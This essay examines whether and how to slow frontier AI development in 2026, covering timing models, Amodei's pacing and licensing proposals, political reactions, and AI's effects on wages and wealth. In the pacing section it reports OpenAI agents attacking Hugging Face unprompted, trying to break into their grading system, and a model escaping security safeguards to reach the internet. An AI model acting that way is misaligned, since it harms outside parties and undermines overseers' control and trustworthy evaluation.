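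About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would mean the deaths of 0.7% of the people now living. A 0.7-percentage-point cut in the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone would save the same number of lives on average. For existing people, a year's delay therefore saves lives on balance only if it cuts the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

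Delay has to reduce the risk from AI much more to benefit the people now alive than to improve humanity's chance of survival. If the risk starts at Ord's 10%, ten years of delay would have to cut it to about 3% to benefit them, but only to 9.3% to make humanity more likely to survive.

The calculation is too favorable to AI in some ways. Even Amodei expects medicine to need five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and he predicts lives of about 150 years, not endless ones. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the threshold would fall to about 0.35 points. It also matters that most people who die in a given year are old. An ordinary cure might give them ten more years, whereas a catastrophe would also kill children with seventy years ahead of them. Existential risks other than AI change the result very little. Ord's estimate for all of them combined comes to about 0.07 points a year,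 a tenth of the toll from ordinary deaths.

The largest omission is future generations. If people who don't exist yet count as much as people who do, the harm from a year's delay is tiny compared with the loss of everyone who could ever live. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian who counts them equally, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. That figure assumes a very long future, which Thorstad's argument gives reason to doubt, but even a few thousand more years of humanity would put the threshold far below 0.7 points. The calculation also leaves out tyranny and other bad futures in which people survive.

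### Two models of the best time to proceed

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time considering only people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now living will die without it. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave them the low death rate of healthy young adults in rich countries, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of annihilation was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

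That compares launching now with never launching, but it is more useful to compare launching now with launching later, when safety research has reduced the risk. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe at launch, *s* the fraction by which another year of safety work would cut it, and *m* the yearly death rate of 0.7%. Waiting another year saves *sp* of the population on average and loses *m*(1 − *p*), because people who die while waiting lose something only if the launch would have gone well. So waiting is worthwhile as long as *p* is above roughly *m*/(*s* + *m*). This is much simpler than Bostrom's model, but it shows how the best waiting time depends on *p* and *s*, the two numbers people disagree about most.

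| Risk removed by each year of safety work | Best wait if risk starts at 5% | If it starts at 20% | If it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 10 years | 37 years |
| 10% | None | 11 years | 24 years |
| 20% | 2 years | 8 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |

(The longest waits are overestimates, because today's population would be growing old and dying faster.)

Someone who thinks the risk is 5% and someone who thinks it is 80% can want AI to advance at very different speeds even if they agree about ethics. Fast progress on safety doesn't always justify a long wait, because the work will be done sooner.

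Among other refinements, Bostrom's model discounts the future and allows extra years of life to become less valuable. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since sick and old people have the least time to wait. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This makes sense if researchers learn much more from studying an actual system than from speculating about one. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

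The economist Charles Jones (2024) considers wealth first in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year that society uses it. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. He assumes that people now value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Continuing is worthwhile as long as this multiple is less than growth divided by risk, which is 10 in this example. The multiple rises as people get richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

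How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have run a risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, because growth divided by risk is only 5. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a one-off risk of at most one in seven.

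Longer lives change this result a lot, as Jones also found, because each extra year of life doesn't lose value the way each extra dollar does. Someone who gives future years full weight would accept up to a 50% risk of death to double their life expectancy. So the case for hurrying rests mainly on medicine, and a person who expects AI to bring cheap goods but few cures should be much more cautious than Bostrom's surgical patient.

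Both models assume that a single decision-maker chooses when to go ahead. In reality, several companies and at least two governments are competing, and any of them can spoil another's plan to wait.

### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

In January 2026, Amodei called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because of competition. By June, his company, Anthropic, wanted AI developers, including itself, to be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* disclosed that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, though code volume is a crude measure of progress.

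In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the American government. They included John Schulman of Thinking Machines, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone together. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, although journalists reported that they had, as in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

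Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation.

The second was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable but equally misaligned group could have been catastrophic. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies, including his own, had similar but less serious incidents.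 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Amodei also says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would, in his view, have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late rather than early.

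He has changed his mind less than the two quotations suggest. He still thinks stopping AI is neither possible nor desirable, and he still holds his January objection about rivals. Most of his September plan is meant to deal with that objection. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, so that rivals could trust its promises. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent that anyone could verify it. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

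### From testing aircraft to licensing training

Amodei had already proposed a law in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that governments should regulate the most advanced AI models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

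Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company proposal with the same title, would apply these rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The plan also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

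The July incident exposed a weakness in the comparison with aircraft. An aircraft on the ground endangers hardly anyone, so it makes sense to inspect it before it carries passengers. But an AI model can attack other computers or help build a more dangerous model while its developer is still testing it, so a check before release would come too late.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would start earlier. The technology analyst Parekh describes its five principles in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026).

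1. *Risk assessment.* A company would have to assess the dangers of a new frontier model whenever it starts to train the model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Thieves can steal an unreleased model as easily as a released one.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
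3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders would work inside each company with about the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do, and check that it follows the safety practices it describes.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* An agency would set thresholds of ability, and a company could not train or deploy a model above one unless its safety and security had improved to match.

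The fourth principle requires drawing a line between acceptable and dangerous uses of AI in AI research. Companies have used models for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently, which Amodei considers harmless. He thinks no company should attempt the other extreme, an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. A waiting period avoids the need to classify every task in between.

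For the fifth, he had considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a computing limit would slow careful and careless companies equally. But regulators can count computing operations, whereas the thresholds need reliable tests of both ability and safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a plan that OpenAI published in June because "most of what would make the regime function has yet to be built", which is largely true of Amodei's thresholds too.

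Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. That is a much bigger step than the waiting period, which got most of the attention.

| | Proposal of June 2026 | Proposal of November 2026 | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| What government could block | Release | Release or training | Not applicable |
| Outside evaluators | Review tests and risk reports | Work inside the company | Have begun work inside the company |
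| Wait before a new model helps build the next | None | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Limits on ability | None beyond the release test | Thresholds tied to safety | No fixed thresholds, but a training delay of at least six weeks |

### How much the waiting periods would slow things down

Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model that "advances the frontier" for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately, as Parekh notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

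A waiting period delays progress by less than its length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make them 1.5 times as fast. In a 90-day wait, they do work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so they are delayed by 30 days. A 14-day wait delays them by about five. If the new model would make them ten times as fast, the 90-day wait delays them by 81 days. The rule therefore sensibly delays progress only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, and much more when self-improvement is taking off.

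For people now alive, postponing every cure by 30 days would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a fatal catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points, or one in 1,700. A month's delay might not reduce the risk even that much, depending on what the company does with the time.

Amodei once asked what anyone would do with extra time, and Anthropic's longer delay gives some idea. The company has put off *pretraining* its next model from November to at least January. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of technical staff have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following them. The company has found and fixed over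 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though that count doesn't measure how serious they were. Better security also protects a model from theft but doesn't make the model behave well.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. The share price was up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, although one morning's trading can't show what a year's delay would cost.

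### Whether the rules would protect big companies from competition

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that favour its largest firms. In remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he wrote that safety tests have fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but the makers of many small custom models cannot. He also complained that the computing threshold is about a hundredth of the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

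The concern about fixed costs is reasonable. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.04% of it and a company with $500 million pays 4%. But Anthropic's June proposal exempts any developer that is below both financial limits, however much computing it uses, so a typical start-up would pay nothing. The November plan likewise covers only companies at or near the frontier. The objection would be much stronger if a bill dropped the financial limits, or if its computing threshold stayed fixed and gradually caught ordinary companies as computing got cheaper.

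Anyone could settle part of this by reading a bill and listing the companies it covers. Settling the rest would take a few years of evidence on whether new companies still reached the frontier and whether evaluators failed the largest companies' models as readily as newcomers' models.

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He thinks market pressure and lawsuits over harmful products already discipline AI companies. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

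Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but it does little about a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth or leaves nobody to sue. Amodei wants to add regulation and keep liability, so a company that obeyed the new law could still be held liable. American companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement under antitrust law. If the department approved a joint waiting period, Sacks would be right that the companies need no antitrust exemption.

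### China and open models

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Parekh recalls that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Elon Musk, welcomed the call within hours, but Huang dissented. Huang and Amodei had already disagreed for years about China and open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Huang has called American export controls a failure because they encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He has also argued that AI is safer when developers work in the open than when a few companies build it in private and ask for trust.

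Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside pacing. The controls matter to his plan because a slowdown in America uses up its lead over China, which he puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-month lead would last for two generations of models if each 90-day wait stopped progress completely, or six if each wait delayed progress by only 30 days.

Both men's positions suit their companies. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, and Anthropic competes with free Chinese models. But their disagreement about export controls is partly factual. Huang is probably right that the controls have backfired if China's domestic chips catch up quickly and the gap between the two countries' best models doesn't widen. Amodei is probably right if Chinese companies remain short of computing power and fall further behind. Regular, independent comparisons of each country's best models, using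 the same tests, would help show which is happening.

Open models are harder to judge. Outsiders can inspect them for hidden faults, but users can also remove their safeguards, and nobody can recall a model after people have copied it. An open model a few months behind the frontier would also weaken any pacing rule, because developers not bound by the rule could use it to build the next model. Researchers could compare how often criminals use open and closed models of similar ability, and measure how much outside inspection has improved the safety of open ones.

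### Those who think slowing down is not enough

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares Amodei to someone driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down a little when he should stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, and the legal minimum that Amodei proposes would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures overstate the delay, because Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that no research happens during the waits.

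Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do, and tell everyone why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports many of the proposed laws but doubts their premise that careful management can make the risk from superintelligence very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the same will be true of much more powerful ones.

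That premise can be tested before superintelligence arrives. Each time a company trains a more capable model, its safety researchers could publish predictions of how the model will behave, and outside evaluators could check them. A long run of accurate predictions would support Amodei's view. If each generation misbehaved in ways nobody had predicted, the case for a halt would be much stronger. But even a perfect record wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, because it would come from systems that people can still control.

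Whether one company should stop alone depends mainly on how competitors respond. Anthropic's delay is a small test of this. If OpenAI and Google also delay their next models, a longer unilateral stop might have some influence, but if they use the time to pull ahead, a longer stop would mostly remove a relatively cautious company from the race. The early signs are mixed. OpenAI had its own delay in September, but the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement with a leap in its Gemini models.

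### Whether Anthropic is the right company to lead

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reports that the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that in February the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in certain circumstances. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and their views range from wanting AI to stop to wanting it to go faster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that Anthropic once counted the safety community as its closest ally.

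Amodei's defence is what he calls a "race to the top". He says that when Anthropic adopts a good practice, other companies copy it to attract the same recruits and customers, and that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. But he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Someone could check both effects by recording how soon competitors adopt each safety practice after Anthropic does, and whether they shorten their own testing after it releases a better model. If competitors shorten their testing but don't adopt the safety practices, the signatories are right about the strategy, even if Amodei is sincere.

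The statement doesn't reflect the company's 14-day wait, which the company announced twelve days later. The next test is in January. Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security. Outsiders could judge whether he keeps this promise only if Anthropic says in advance what progress would be enough, or if the embedded evaluators can publish their own view with fewer redactions than Anthropic made to METR's last report.

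### Who could enforce a slower pace

So far nobody sets the pace of AI development. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. By 2 December, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement". On the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. They admitted that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. But Parekh notes that their proposal includes no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement.

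Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported in September that Congress was divided when the companies first asked for limits. Lawmakers have also grown tired of the AI leaders making the request, and by October Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, described those leaders as a political liability. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would still need the signature of a president whose adviser opposes the main proposal, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

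Individual states may act sooner. California and New York already require AI developers to publish safety information, and Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can be stricter. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. A large state can influence the whole industry because companies rarely want to give up its customers, but the state would struggle to enforce a rule about training done elsewhere.

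No American law would bind developers in other countries. On 30 November, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea. Burnham wants the international principles first and a British AI law later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

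The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact could in principle reach every country with a leading AI company. But a government could sign its promise to keep humans in control and still let a company use each new model to build the next one immediately. To affect the pace, countries would have to agree on something like Amodei's waiting period and let each other's inspectors check compliance, as the United States and China do in the deal imagined in *AI 2040*. So far, the two countries have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

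## Income and ownership when machines do most of the work

Slowing AI down would give workers more time to adjust, but it wouldn't determine who gets the income once machines do most of the work. In the best-known precedent, Britain's Industrial Revolution, new machines made the country richer long before most workers benefited much.

### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

From 1780 to 1840, British output per worker grew by 46%, but real wages grew by only 12%. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the lag ended. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%.

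Allen argues that inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine created a need for capital that took Britain decades to meet. The country had to build factories for the new machines and houses for its growing cities. Machines and workers could hardly replace each other, so the shortage of capital kept wages down and raised the return to its owners from about 10% a year to over 20%. Profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%. Workers saved almost nothing, but owners invested roughly a fifth of their profits, and by the middle of the nineteenth century the country had enough capital. From then on, inventions raised wages along with output. Cheap American grain and emigration also helped, though Allen thinks wages would have risen without them.

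Population growth was part of the cause, because every new worker needed equipment and a home. When Allen runs his model without population growth, the pause disappears.

Historians still dispute the figures. Gregory Clark has argued that wages grew faster than Allen believes and output more slowly, so that workers were the main winners. Allen replies that Clark's price index is worse in some respects than the older one, and that even Clark's figures show a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Purchasing power can lag while labour's share holds steady if the things workers buy become more expensive relative to the things they make. For example, a weaver who always gets half the value of his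 cloth can buy less bread if cloth gets cheaper and bread doesn't.

If Allen is right, a tax on profits could have helped workers, although it might also have delayed the investment that eventually raised their wages. Cheaper food would have done more if Crafts is right. An AI boom that made software nearly free but left rents high would be closer to Crafts's account.

The comparison with AI holds in some ways. Companies are again investing heavily in equipment, and its owners are likely to benefit first. AI could also expand the labor supply as a population boom does, since each copy of a capable system is in effect another worker. But the British pause ended because the new machines needed people to run them. If AI systems can run the machines too, more investment might never make workers scarce.

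### Why more machines might not raise wages

Trammell and Patel (2025) build their argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* on this difference. In the past, they write, hammers lost value when there weren't enough hands to use them, and hands gained value as hammers became plentiful. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is high when machines can easily replace people. Allen estimates it at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810.

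The table shows what a standard economic model predicts if workers start with 60% of all income, the amount of capital grows a hundredfold, and the number of workers stays the same.

| How easily machines replace people | Output | Wages | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high | 99% |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 13% |
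| Perfectly | 41 times as high | Unchanged | 1.5% |

Workers can therefore lose most of their share of income and still become richer, as they do in the middle row. Wages don't fall even in the bottom row. They would fall only if people and machines competed for something scarce, such as land or energy, or for a limited amount of work that anyone will pay for.

Amodei expects AI to be harder on workers than earlier machines were, partly because it is improving faster than people can retrain. It is also learning many kinds of work at once, including the accountancy and consulting that a replaced lawyer might turn to, whereas a farm worker replaced by a tractor could go to a factory. And while earlier machines left gaps that people could fill, developers can find what an AI does badly and train the next version to do it well.

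Economists usually reply that companies adopt technology slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue. French evidence partly supports them, since adoption was quick but the benefits were slow. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a survey of some 7,000 firms in which two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI by early 2026, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains. The firms expected that within three years they would see larger gains, a moderate loss of jobs and no significant fall in their prices. If they are right about prices, most of the gains will go first to the firms and their owners, as in Allen's account.

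People may also keep paying for some work because a human does it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet fans still pay to watch humans play. Suppose the economy becomes 20 times as large, and its owners spend a tenth of all income on teachers, musicians, waiters and others whom they want to be human. Those workers would together earn twice as much as the whole economy produces now, or more than three times what all workers earn today. If the owners spend only 1%, the total would be a third of what all workers earn today. A preference for human workers could therefore support many people, but only if the people with money have that preference.

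### What comparative advantage guarantees

Another common reply relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that people can gain from trade even with someone better than them at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because it leaves more time for surgery. The economist Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid jobs for the same reason, as long as computing power stays scarce.

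If one hour on an AI chip can produce either research worth $1,000 or 100 routine reports, each report the AI writes costs $10 in lost research. An employer will therefore pay a person who can write one report an hour up to $10 an hour, even though the AI is a hundred times faster.

If companies build so many chips that an hour on one is worth only $50, a report written by AI costs 50 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that. Someone who writes one report an hour for ten hours a day earns $5. If food and a room cost $20 a day, they have a job but can't live on it. They still have a comparative advantage in writing reports. This is consistent with the theory, which implies that there will be something worth paying people to do, but not that the pay will cover their food.

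The calculation could turn out better, since AI would probably make many goods cheaper, although a room might cost more because data centres and solar farms also need land. It could also turn out worse because, as Amodei points out, when AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even small costs of dealing with people could outweigh the benefit of hiring them. If explaining the task and checking the report takes 60 cents' worth of AI time, the person doesn't get the job.

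### The evidence from 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three rose by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

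Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it as an aid.

It is less clear that AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026), criticizing an earlier version of the study, call that explanation flawed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which could have made employers more cautious about hiring. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. But they also find that the gap shrinks when they account for the education each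 occupation requires, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. They call their results descriptive and make no causal claim.

*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a French study of hiring in more than 1,500 occupations, found a similar pattern. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The difference is much smaller for older workers. Yet firms that use AI intensively have about as many employees as other firms, because fewer people are leaving. This suggests that some of the fall in hiring of young people is because fewer jobs are becoming vacant. People might be staying in their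 jobs because they fear AI, but a weak economy would have the same effect.

Statistics Canada found that young people were having more trouble getting hired but that AI was not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs that AI can hardly do. The Bank of Canada is slightly more worried. Its *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* reports little sign of a large effect but some indications that people in the occupations most exposed to AI are finding it harder to get work.

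A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, most of the shortfall comes from workers who were never hired. But a comparison with a past trend can't identify a cause, and the decline began when AI could do very little office work unaided. Companies that overhired during the pandemic would also have cut back in 2023.

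All this evidence is compatible with AI having made it harder to start a career, but none of it shows that AI has reduced the total number of jobs. The pattern also doesn't look much like Engels' pause, when industrial workers mostly had jobs but their pay lagged behind output. At the ADP firms, base pay has changed little, but who gets a job has changed. The ADP data also end in June, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

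A better test would compare similar firms before and after they adopt AI. Even that is difficult, because firms that adopt early may be growing faster anyway, and firms that haven't adopted AI may stop hiring because they expect to adopt it. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

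### Whether wealth would concentrate without limit

If wages stopped mattering, people would live on what they own or on what others give them. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when abundant capital made workers more valuable, but would be right under full automation.

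Suppose one family has $1 million, earns a 10% return each year and spends a fifth of the return. Another has $100,000, earns 6% and needs nearly all of that to live on, so its wealth grows by only 1% a year. After 50 years the first family has about $47 million and the second has $164,000, so the first has gone from being 10 times as rich as the second to nearly 290 times as rich. Today the second family would also have wages, which tend to rise as the economy grows. Patel expects the descendants of "the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors" to end up controlling all the galaxies.

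Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a progressive tax on capital in every country at once, because investors could move their money out of any country that imposed the tax alone. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that their essay treats several separate questions as one, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. A high capital share of income doesn't by itself make a global tax the only remedy. If everyone owned a similar amount of capital, the share of income paid as wages could fall to zero without increasing inequality.

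Economists usually warn that workers bear part of any tax on capital, because the tax discourages investment and workers with less equipment earn less. This objection depends on machines making workers more valuable. In the bottom row of the earlier table, where people would most need the tax revenue, wages are the same however much capital there is, so the tax can't reduce them. It could still slow growth and leave less to share.

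The best tax rate on capital depends heavily on when governments introduce the tax. Hemel (2024) explains in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* that, before anyone has saved anything, a well-known theorem puts the best rate at zero. Once everyone has finished saving, the best rate is generally thought to be 100%, because the tax can't change decisions people have already made. Real governments are always somewhere in between. If they seize the fortunes that AI creates, investors in the next technology will expect the same treatment, but if they wait, the fortunes will be larger and their owners harder to tax.

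In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz objects to the whole debate, complaining that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated and possibly absurd assumptions. The biggest one here is that shares bought in 2026 will still entitle their owners to something in a world run by vastly more intelligent machines. Neither a misaligned AI nor a dictator would necessarily respect property rights. That is a good reason not to treat a large portfolio as protection against every AI future, but the distribution of wealth could still matter in futures where property rights survive.

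### Paying people who can't earn a living

Governments have many ways to help people who lose income. Most were designed for workers who will find another job, so they might perform differently if hardly anyone could.

| Measure | If many workers have to take lower-paid jobs | If hardly anyone can live on wages |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Replaces part of the loss | Pays nothing to people without jobs |
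| Taxes on capital or AI | Raise money but may discourage investment | Supply most of the revenue for everything else |
| Cash payments | Reduce poverty | Can support everyone, but only while governments keep paying |
| Personal capital accounts | Add a little to wages | Support people whose accounts are large and who keep them |
| A public fund | Adds a little to wages | Can support everyone if it is very large |

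*Wage insurance* pays workers who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference in pay. An American programme for people over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify with workers slightly too young. The eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more over the following years, and the programme paid for itself. Wage insurance would work well for an accountant who becomes a teacher. But if the only work available pays 50 cents an hour, an extra $5,000 a year isn't enough to live on, and someone with no job gets nothing.

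About half of American federal revenue comes from personal income tax and another third from payroll taxes, and most of both depends on wages. A government that expects wages to collapse needs another source, such as taxes on profits, wealth or spending, or a *token tax* on the text that AI systems process. AI companies can't avoid a token tax by reporting low profits. But the tax makes AI more expensive for all users, including hospitals, and it misses income that goes to landowners or chip makers. A tax on all profits or all large fortunes wouldn't require anyone to guess which companies will benefit most from AI.

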